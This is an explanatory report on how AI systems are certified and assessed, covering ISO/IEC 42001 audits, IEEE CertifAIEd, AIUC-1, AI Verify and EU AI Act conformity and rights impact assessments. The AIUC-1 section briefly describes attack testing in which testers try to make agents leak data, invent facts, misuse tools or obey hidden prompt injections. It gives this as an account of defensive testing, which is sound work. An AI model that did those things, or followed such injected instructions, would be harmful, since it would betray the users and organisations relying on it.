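(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

When auditors find that the company hasn't met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A missing signature would probably be a minor one, while a product with no impact assessment would probably be a major one, because it casts doubt on whether the management system works. The company must correct major nonconformities before it can get a certificate, and if the certifier can't confirm the corrections within six months, it has to repeat the second stage of the audit. For minor nonconformities, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct them.

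The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides. The certificate lasts three years. The certification body does a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year, and a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

The supermarket can ask the certifier whether the certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential unless the software company shares it. An applicant in New York can at least look up the ratios an employer has posted.

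### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO (2025) issued the rules for AI certifiers in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, from the British standards body BSI (2025), explains that certifiers needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. A supermarket that receives an older certificate should ask which rules the certifier used and whether it has since moved to the new ones.

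Few people have all the skills needed to audit AI. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, lists technical AI knowledge, auditing, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. The January 2025 final draft from ISO (2025) lets a certifier cover these skills with a team. The team must understand the "technical area", meaning the type of AI, its use, or both. For the CV tool, one auditor might know language models and another recruitment. A team that had only audited factory cameras should not qualify.

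The draft also bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They can't carry out a client's internal audit either, even if it is called an "inspection". They may teach public courses if they give only generic information. During an audit they may point out a weakness, but they may not recommend a specific solution. These rules stop auditors from assessing their own advice, but they don't address the separate problem that the client pays the certifier.

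Certifiers must also have insurance or equivalent cover, in proportion to their clients' turnover. It covers failures in the certification work. The draft specifies that it is not product liability, so a rejected applicant could not expect compensation from it for harm the CV tool caused.

The length of an audit depends partly on how many people at the company work on its AI, and certifiers adjust this baseline for other factors. The number of staff is a reasonable guide to how many interviews and records the auditors need to get through. It doesn't show how much harm the AI could do, because twenty people can run a tool that ranks a million applicants.

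### What the auditor checks about impact

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. The company must carry out the assessments, keep the results and take them into account when addressing risks. An auditor can therefore raise a nonconformity if the company assessed only the risk to its own reputation, or wrote the assessment after the release it was supposed to inform.

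The company also has to set criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it chooses them itself. This can produce odd results. Suppose two companies make CV tools:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rule | Senior managers review any impact ratio below 0.8 | Senior managers review any impact ratio below 0.5 |
| Ratio for women at release | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Did senior managers review it? | No | No |
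| Likely finding | Nonconformity | Conforms |

Company A's tool is less unequal than company B's, but its audit result is worse. A demanding auditor might ask company B to justify its rule, and company B might face problems under anti-discrimination law, but the standard sets no minimum ratio for it to meet. Companies also learn from this that a strict internal rule gives auditors more failures to find.

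ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a joint paper by an accountants' professional body and an accounting firm, divides AI assessments into three types. Governance assessments examine policies, processes and people. Conformity assessments compare an AI system with laws or standards. Performance assessments measure how well the system works, for example its accuracy or whether it discriminates. ACCA and EY point out that the types overlap, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can count as both governance and conformity. It isn't a performance assessment, because the auditors may read the company's test results but don't have to test the system themselves, for example by running a CV-screening tool on applications.

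### Three schemes for products

#### IEEE CertifAIEd

The engineers' association IEEE offers certification for individual products, services and systems, with criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification*, an authorised assessor first works with the developer to agree on the scope and draw up an ethical risk profile, which determines the criteria that apply. The developer then collects its evidence in a document called a Case for Ethics. A separate authorised certifier reviews this document, issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry.

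An early pilot involved software that Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's municipal utility group, had built to sort more than 1,000 customer emails a day into about 15 categories. Staff still read every email and wrote the replies. IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, by Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the utility, describes the assessment. Five IEEE experts considered whether the software might undermine any of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They rated it low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. The utility then had to supply evidence on 43 points, from error analysis to human authority. It submitted 150 pages of technical documents, screenshots, meeting minutes and strategy papers.

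The experts gave feedback on all 43 points, not just a pass or fail, and Schabus found many of their suggestions useful. But they assessed evidence the utility had compiled, and Schabus describes no independent test of the software on new emails. IEEE describes the certification as an assessment of ethics governance during design and implementation. So although the certificate names a product, much of the evidence concerns how people built and managed it. Low-risk email sorting is also an easy case, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the scheme would handle a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6.

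The German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to Digicust, an Austrian startup that automates customs paperwork. The certification process took about a year and finished in summer 2024. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* describes the steps and links to the public registry, but gives no validity period for product certificates.

In 2026 IEEE added a cheaper option that buyers could easily mistake for certification. Trained individuals can assess a product and let the company use a logo reading "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. A company pays $499 a year to list an assessed product, and a one-off $2,999 to upgrade to full certification.

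#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to *What is AIUC-1*, by the voice software company ElevenLabs, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

AIUC-1 always includes attacks on the product, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or follow hostile instructions hidden in a message (prompt injection). The security company Mindgard puts the number of test scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained*. The audit firm Sensiba says auditors also review the agent's code, configuration and logs.

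Passing 5,000 tests can rule out frequent failures, but not rare ones. If an agent resisted all 5,000 attacks, and these were a fair sample of the attacks it would meet, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%, at the usual 95% confidence. An agent facing 100,000 hostile messages a year might then fail against up to 60 of them. Real attackers also look for attacks the testers left out.

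An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific system and lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. Fin estimates that certification takes 4 to 10 weeks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists what third parties must test for each quarter, including high-risk advice, bias and deception.

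The main difference from the ISO chain is that one organisation, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Schellman, its first authorised auditor, describes a process in which the AIUC team helps the client fix gaps in its policies and technology, then runs the tests. Schellman works only as an assessor and judges the evidence at the end. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier that helped a client in this way would break the rules on consulting.

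Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, considers this arrangement the scheme's most serious weakness. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them an incentive to be strict, since they would lose money when certified agents caused damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. In the safety and society categories, documents alone can satisfy some controls. He still considers a report useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls, and advises buyers to check which model versions it covers.

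Companies can overstate what a certificate shows. When Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI for accountants and auditors, announced its certificate in May, it described the audit as validating that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. The auditor had found that the agents met the requirements of AIUC-1. That should reassure a customer worried about data leaks, but it does not show that an agent will spot an error in a company's accounts.

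#### AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation has developed it as open-source software since 2023. It is a testing framework, not a certification scheme. A company runs the toolkit on its own system to test its fairness, its robustness and how far its outputs can be explained. The company also answers questions about its processes, arranged under 11 principles such as transparency and human oversight. The software compiles the test results and answers into a report.

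AI Verify's original tests suited models that classify or predict from tables and images. The AI Verify Foundation later released a separate toolkit, Moonshot, for language models. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe, and a company can keep its report private. The CV tool's report could still be more useful to the supermarket than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it would contain measured error rates for men and women. But the supermarket would have to trust the company's choice of test data, or pay someone to repeat the tests.

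| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | AIUC-1 | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Management system, within a chosen scope | Product, service or system | A specific AI agent | A specific AI system |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Developer's evidence against ethical criteria | Documents, code, logs and attack tests | Software tests and answers about processes |
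| Validity | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Not given on IEEE's product page | 12 months, with tests every three months | No certificate to expire |
| Who decides | Certification body, which may be accredited | IEEE-authorised certifier | AIUC, after an audit by a firm it has accredited | Nobody; the company tests itself |
| Public information | Status and scope, on request | Entry in a registry | A trustmark for companies in a security registry | Whatever the company releases |

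The registry in the AIUC-1 column belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Companies on the registry can add the trustmark if they hold the certificate. A trustmark is easy to check, but it gives much less information than the test results behind it.

### When the model underneath changes

The CV tool runs on a language model that the software company licenses from a supplier. If the supplier replaces the model, the tool may rank applicants differently, even though its name and interface stay the same.

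An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid when a company changes an AI system but not its management system. The company's own procedures should lead it to repeat the impact assessment, and auditors may check whether it did at their next visit, which could be almost a year later. Certifiers can also carry out special audits between visits, and can suspend a certificate or reduce its scope, but only if they hear about the change. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the health-care certifier AACI, shows the usual arrangement, in which clients must report changes that affect their three-year certificates and the certifier then reviews the effect.

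A product certificate can become outdated because the product may change after the certifier tests it. The risk grows the longer a certificate lasts. Under the EU's AI Act, some certificates last up to four or five years, although substantial changes require a new assessment, according to DATUREX's *Art. 44 AI Act*. Physical products are starting to have the same problem. The American safety certifier UL is seeing more devices that learn in use or receive wireless updates, according to I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services*.

 

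One remedy is a **re-testing trigger**, a rule for which changes require a new test. For the CV tool, the rule could require a new test if the impact ratio moves by more than 0.02. The company should measure that change from the version the certifier tested, not from the previous version, because small changes add up. If the ratio starts at 0.90 and each update lowers it by 0.015, no single update exceeds the limit, but after seven updates the ratio is 0.795.

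A ratio can also stay the same when different people are selected. In the first section's example, the tool shortlisted 150 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men. A new model might shortlist the same numbers but replace 90 of the 350 people. Yorke's eight versions of one classifier showed a somewhat similar pattern, with nearly equal accuracy but different labels on about a quarter of the questions. A sensible trigger would also count how many individual decisions changed.

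A **versioned certificate** names the model version, instructions, tools and settings, and lapses when any of them changes. This avoids arguments about what counts as a significant change, but makes the certificate hard to keep current. If the supplier updates its model every two months, a process as long as Digicust's would finish about six versions late. Even Fin's 4 to 10 weeks could take up most of the time between updates. The company could stay on the old model, but only until the supplier withdrew it, and it might miss security fixes in the meantime.

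With **continuous monitoring**, the company or certifier watches results in use. This finds problems that testers did not anticipate, but only after they have affected people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply each week, and the tool shortlists 40% of both. After an update, it shortlists only 32% of the women. In the first week after the update, the 8-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. After four weeks it is about 2.4, and the company has good reason to investigate. By then, about 32 women have missed a place on the shortlist.

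AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a compromise. If updates arrive at random, an updated agent runs for about six weeks on average before its next scheduled test, and for three months at worst. In a stronger design, the company would run a fixed set of tests before each update, the certifier would list the approved versions in a public register, and monitoring would catch problems the tests missed. The certifier could audit whether the company ran the tests and acted on the results.

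### How many certificates, and do they help?

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports about 1.47 million certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. It gives no total for AI because ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it lists. The quality management total was 837,978 a year earlier, but the 76% increase is probably due more to changes in reporting than to newly certified companies.

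Interest in the AI standard seems to be growing. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) describe a surge over the previous year, though they work for Schellman, which sells the audits. Backers of AIUC-1 cite a consortium of security leaders, with more than 60 members according to Schellman and more than 250 according to Sensiba. These figures count supporters rather than certified agents.

It is harder to tell whether certified companies make less harmful products. BDO, another firm in the assurance business, argues in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that the standard's requirements help ensure that AI is fair, transparent and secure. Testing that claim would require data on outcomes, such as impact ratios or complaints, from certified companies and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones could mislead, because careful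 companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. There has also been little time to collect such data, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and even the earliest certificates are only now approaching renewal.

### Should anyone certify the management system?

Critics can fairly object that the company chooses the scope and sets its own limits on risk, and that auditors see only a sample of its work. Buyers may read the certificate as approval of a product that no auditor tested. Paperwork could also use up money that the company would otherwise have spent on better testing.

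The best argument for certifying procedures is that a good procedure still applies after a system is updated, whereas a test result describes only one version. A company with dozens of AI systems can't have an outsider test every change, but it can make somebody responsible for each one, keep records and investigate complaints. Auditors can check all of this. Without such records, a product tester or a regulator would have much less evidence to work with after something went wrong.

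ISO/IEC 42001 also benefits from an existing accreditation system, in which separate organisations write the standard, issue certificates and supervise the certifiers. AIUC-1 has more demanding technical tests, but one company fills most of these roles.

Buyers can combine the two approaches. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so that auditors don't repeat checks. For the CV tool, the management audit could cover how the company handles updates and complaints, and the product scheme could set a required test and a minimum result. The supermarket would then need to see the version tested, the ratios and the date, as well as the certificate.

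## How does the EU AI Act tie assessment to market access?

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a company may not sell a high-risk AI system in the EU until it has assessed the system against the Act's requirements and declared in writing that the system meets them. For most of these systems, the company does the assessment itself, without an outside check before the sale. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess how their use could affect people's rights.

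These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the **provider** and the organisation that uses it the **deployer**. For the CV tool, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

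### From classification to the CE mark

The provider first works out whether its system is high-risk. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

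A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. Software that converts CVs into a single format might qualify. A tool that profiles candidates from their CVs would not, because the Act treats every Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the Commission has drafted guidance with practical examples to help companies classify their systems.

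A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can ask for those reasons. In 2026 the European Union shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. European inspectors will therefore have a list to consult, which New York's inspectors lack, but will still have to find the providers that neither claim an exemption nor comply.

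Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias and gaps, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must also give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system. The Act doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate for a CV-screening tool or how far its selection rates for men and women may differ.

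The technical documentation holds the evidence. For the CV tool, it would describe the model, training data and test methods, and include measurements of accuracy and possible discrimination, with signed and dated test reports. The provider keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

The conformity assessment comes next. Under the usual procedure, called internal control, the provider's own staff verify that the quality management system meets Article 17, examine the technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

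The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. It also registers itself and the system in the EU database. After that it can sell the system throughout the EU.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The software company would have to decide whether a new language model from its supplier counts as a substantial modification.

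### Which systems need a notified body

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. It reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also examine the training data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests.

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing | The provider |
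| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are therefore the only Annex III systems that can need a notified body. In the recitals to the 2024 Act, the EU reasoned that professional certifiers had experience of product safety but Annex III systems posed different kinds of risk, so it made sense to limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend it to other uses later.

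Even AI in a regulated product doesn't always need assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, and the European Union confirmed in 2026 that adding high-risk AI doesn't remove that option.

The supply of qualified notified bodies is also a problem. A body must be designated for the kinds of AI it assesses, and countries were late in setting up their designation systems. The 2026 regulation allows a single application where product law already provides for one. It also lets bodies already notified for regulated products assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for those products apply, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

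### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a **presumption of conformity**.

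Suppose an inspector doubts that the CV company examined its data properly for bias. Without a harmonised standard, the company has to explain why its own method was good enough. With one, it can show that it followed the prescribed method, and the inspector would need to show that it didn't or that the standard falls short. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission repeats this limit in its request to the standards organisations, which refers to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

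The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, in any sector. It had no special legal effect until 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

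EN 18286 supports Article 17, so it covers how the software company runs its processes. Following it creates no presumption that the CV tool's data, accuracy or human oversight meet Articles 9 to 15. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption at all, because the Official Journal doesn't list that standard.

The draft standard closest to an impact assessment is prEN 18228, on risk management. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported in February that the drafters had finished it in December and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. CEN and CENELEC have worked on a separate document about assessing impacts on fundamental rights, which was at the pre-draft stage in October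 2024, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*.

Companies can comply without standards, but each must then decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and how to test it. Two systems could therefore carry the same CE mark after quite different tests. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out a defensible method, while small ones may just guess.

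Biometric systems are the only group in Annex III subject to outside checks. While the standards are delayed, a provider of facial recognition must use a notified body. Once the full set of standards is available and the provider applies it, the provider may choose internal control instead. Completing the standards could therefore reduce these checks.

### What else changed in 2026

The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The Commission had first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

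EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that speed, a standard adopted after August 2027 would miss the December start.

Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A scoring company that launches in November 2027 could avoid the assessment that a competitor launching in January 2028 must complete. The company would eventually have to update its product, but the exemption would give it a reason to keep the changes small.

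The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance. It moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. It let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had reserved for the smallest. It also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring products after sale with a voluntary one, which the Commission will publish by September 2027.

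The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers, which could make bias testing easier. Missing data was one of the main weaknesses of New York's audits, although permission to process data doesn't oblige applicants to supply it.

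### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

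The supermarket would not have to do this assessment for the CV tool because it is a private employer, but a city council that bought the same tool would. Applicants have the same interest in fair treatment in both cases, so the distinction is hard to justify by the harm alone. In its report on high-risk AI, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) stresses the effects of AI on decisions about who receives benefits or asylum, where people can't take their case to a different provider. This lack of choice is a good reason to include public bodies, but a weaker reason to exempt large employers.

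The assessment must describe:

- the deployer's process and how the system fits into it
- how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

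Deployers must update the assessment when any of this changes. They can reuse earlier work in similar cases, including an impact assessment by the provider. If they have already done a data protection impact assessment, they can cite or copy its relevant sections, according to *Article 27*.

The deployer must send the assessment results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require that authority to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. The 2024 text also doesn't list violations of Article 27 among those that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends on national law.

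#### The official template

Deployers will have to use an official questionnaire, which is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with help from FRA and published it on 16 November 2026 for public comment until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must do the assessment and when. The Commission also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems and plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

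Researchers had already begun to fill the gap. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a model template more than two years before the Commission's draft. *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues), a method from the University of Milan and the consultancy Deloitte, puts a system through a series of gates so that only the relevant impacts are assessed in detail. The paper also observed that, without an accepted reference framework, organisations' compliance efforts were inconsistent and hard to replicate.

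A common form will help with that, but it won't settle how to rate the risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, offers one method. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors using this method rate likelihood and severity separately for each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. This prevents the common mistake of letting low ratings hide a severe effect. For example, a system rated 4 for its effect on non-discrimination and 1 for each of four other rights would average only 1.6. Canada's questionnaire can hide a severe effect in a similar way. Rijo calls the note's approach the Commission's method, but the note states that it is not official EU guidance.

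### One credit-scoring system, two assessments

Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, which uses it to decide on personal loans. The company, as the provider, must carry out the conformity assessment, and the bank, as the deployer, must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. A bank that built the system for its own use would have to do both.

The company tests the system on loan records from across the country. At the cut-off score the company recommends, 60% of men and 54% of women qualify, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company records the figures in the technical documentation, decides that they are acceptable, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark.

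The bank wants to lend more cautiously, so it sets a higher cut-off. Now 30% of men and 21% of women qualify, and the ratio is 0.70. The company's documentation is still accurate, and the system's CE mark is still valid. A careful provider would have tested several cut-offs, but could not have tested them on every customer's applicants.

| | The scoring company | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
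| Main question | Does the system meet Articles 9 to 15? | Whom could this bank's use of the system harm, and what will the bank do about it? |
| When | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| Who does it | The company's staff | The bank's staff |
| If the result is bad | The company may not sell the system until it meets the requirements | Article 27 sets no pass mark |
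| Who receives it | The authority, on request | The authority, through the template |

The bank's assessment is the natural place to discover the fall from 0.90 to 0.70, but Article 27 requires the bank to describe the risks but not to measure them. The bank could therefore quote the company's ratio of 0.90 and call the risk of discrimination low. New York's law does almost the reverse, requiring a figure but no account of how the employer uses the tool. A good template would require a figure, an account of how the deployer uses the tool, and the deployer's actual cut-off.

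The bank also may not need an assessment if its scoring system went on sale before December 2027. The grace period for products already on the market appears to cover the bank, because it applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers.

### What reaches the public

A rejected borrower could look up the scoring system in the EU database and find a description of its purpose, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions are the most informative of these because they must include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The technical documentation, including the full test reports, remains private.

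The borrower would not find the bank's assessment. Article 27 requires the bank to notify the authority but not to publish anything. When the deployer is a public authority, it must register its use of the system and add a summary of the findings. So a summary of a city's assessment of its benefits software will usually be public, while a bank's assessment of its lending software will not. (Entries about policing and migration go into a restricted part of the database.)

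Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must answer them without undue delay under the 2026 regulation. These bodies could use the bank's assessment to investigate a pattern of complaints, even though the people who complained couldn't read it.

### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

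In an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University says the Act is part of EU product safety policy and also makes protecting fundamental rights a primary objective. Critics doubt that product safety tools can protect those rights.

Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle handle may get and on how to calculate an impact ratio for a loan system. But whether a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable depends on why the groups differ, whether the bank could lend as safely in another way, and how much weight those reasons carry in law. Courts decide such questions case by case. If a standard leaves the threshold to the provider, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, the provider gets a presumption of conformity for a limit it chose itself. If the standard sets a number, private organisations have decided how much inequality is legally presumed to be acceptable.

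Who writes the standards matters for the same reason. Companies can spare staff for years of committee meetings more easily than charities can. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Europe's network of national human rights institutions asked for assessment methods and benchmarks based on human rights standards, and for assessors with expertise in rights (ENNHRI, 2025).

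Defenders reply that a broad legal duty does little to help a developer who doesn't know how to carry it out. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* argues that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. The European consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the start and pressed for clear requirements. The presumption can be rebutted, and a rejected borrower can sue for discrimination whatever standard the provider followed.

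Both sides are right about different parts of the work. Standards could specify which groups to test, how to handle missing data and how to report uncertainty, which would make results from different providers much easier to compare. But legislators, regulators and courts should decide how much harm is acceptable, and people might wrongly treat a finished standard as if it had answered that question too.

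### Is the provider's own word enough?

The objection to internal control is that the company that profits from the sale decides whether its product is good enough to sell. For hiring, credit, benefits and most policing systems, no one else checks the product before it is sold. Market surveillance authorities can inspect products later, but New York's regulator missed most of the possible violations at the companies it reviewed. European authorities will have stronger powers and access to the technical documentation, but they were late to start.

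The main arguments for internal control are cost and speed. If 1,000 systems each needed one new assessment a year, and a notified body could complete 40 a year, Europe would need 25 bodies with staff who understood both AI and, say, consumer lending. Digicust's voluntary certification under IEEE's scheme took about a year, and a wait that long would delay safety fixes as well as new products. The cost would be hardest for small companies to afford.

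Defenders also point to decades of product safety law, under which makers of many ordinary goods sign their own declarations and face penalties if they are false. The comparison is fair up to a point, but complaints are a much poorer safeguard for credit than for a product like a kettle. Someone who gets a shock from a kettle knows at once and can complain, and the authority can trace the fault. A woman whom the scoring system wrongly rejects sees only a refusal and can't compare her result with those of similar men.

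The recital's argument that certifiers lack experience will also be weaker in 2030 than it was in 2024, because certification firms are already training AI auditors. The Commission could use its power to require assessment by notified bodies for a few uses first, such as credit scoring or benefits. Until then, publishing more of the providers' test results would at least let outsiders check some of the work.

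### One method with published findings

Before the Act was final, civil society groups asked for a more uniform assessment method. *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), proposed that both providers and deployers assess the impact of their systems, using a method that the Commission would develop. High-risk systems would go through a detailed module and all others through a basic one. The method would allow for consulting outsiders, and organisations would publish the key findings. ECNL argued that a basic assessment would not be an onerous cost, and that it would help developers identify early any risks that might make a product unacceptable.

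The Act adopted part of this. There will be a common questionnaire, but only for the deployers that Article 27 covers, and private deployers need not publish their findings. Consultation is also optional. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory process, notes that Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders, but a suggestion in a recital creates no duty. ENNHRI had asked for public consultation on the template and accompanying guidance, and the Commission has now provided both. ENNHRI also asked for meaningful transparency and effective remedies, which a template can't supply by itself.

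ECNL has since turned to helping organisations do assessments well. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a joint guide that aims to make the assessment part of how an organisation governs its AI rather than a formality. Publishing assessments would do more to prevent them from becoming a formality, because outsiders could read the answers and challenge the weak ones.

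### Did the 2026 changes only buy time?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On her account, companies will face largely the same duties, but sixteen months later for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products.

The description is a little harsh, since the changes for small companies, machinery and bias testing are real. But the main requirements for a CV tool or a credit-scoring system are almost the same as before, so the delay is useful only if the EU uses it to finish the standards, the template and the national authorities. The EU made the Commission responsible for having support measures ready in time, but with a year left, there is one standard in force and a draft questionnaire.

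The wait leaves people who apply for loans and jobs with less protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still cover them, but the systems used to evaluate them can stay on the market without a conformity assessment until the deadline. Some systems that go on sale before then will remain exempt until their makers redesign them.

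## How are developers of the most capable models to be audited?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of general-purpose AI to hire an outside auditor every year. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will each hire one by 31 December 2026. Under both arrangements, auditors will mostly check whether a developer follows rules it wrote itself, as they do for ISO/IEC 42001. The value of such an audit depends on what the auditors can see, how long they spend, and whether they examine the whole company or only one model.

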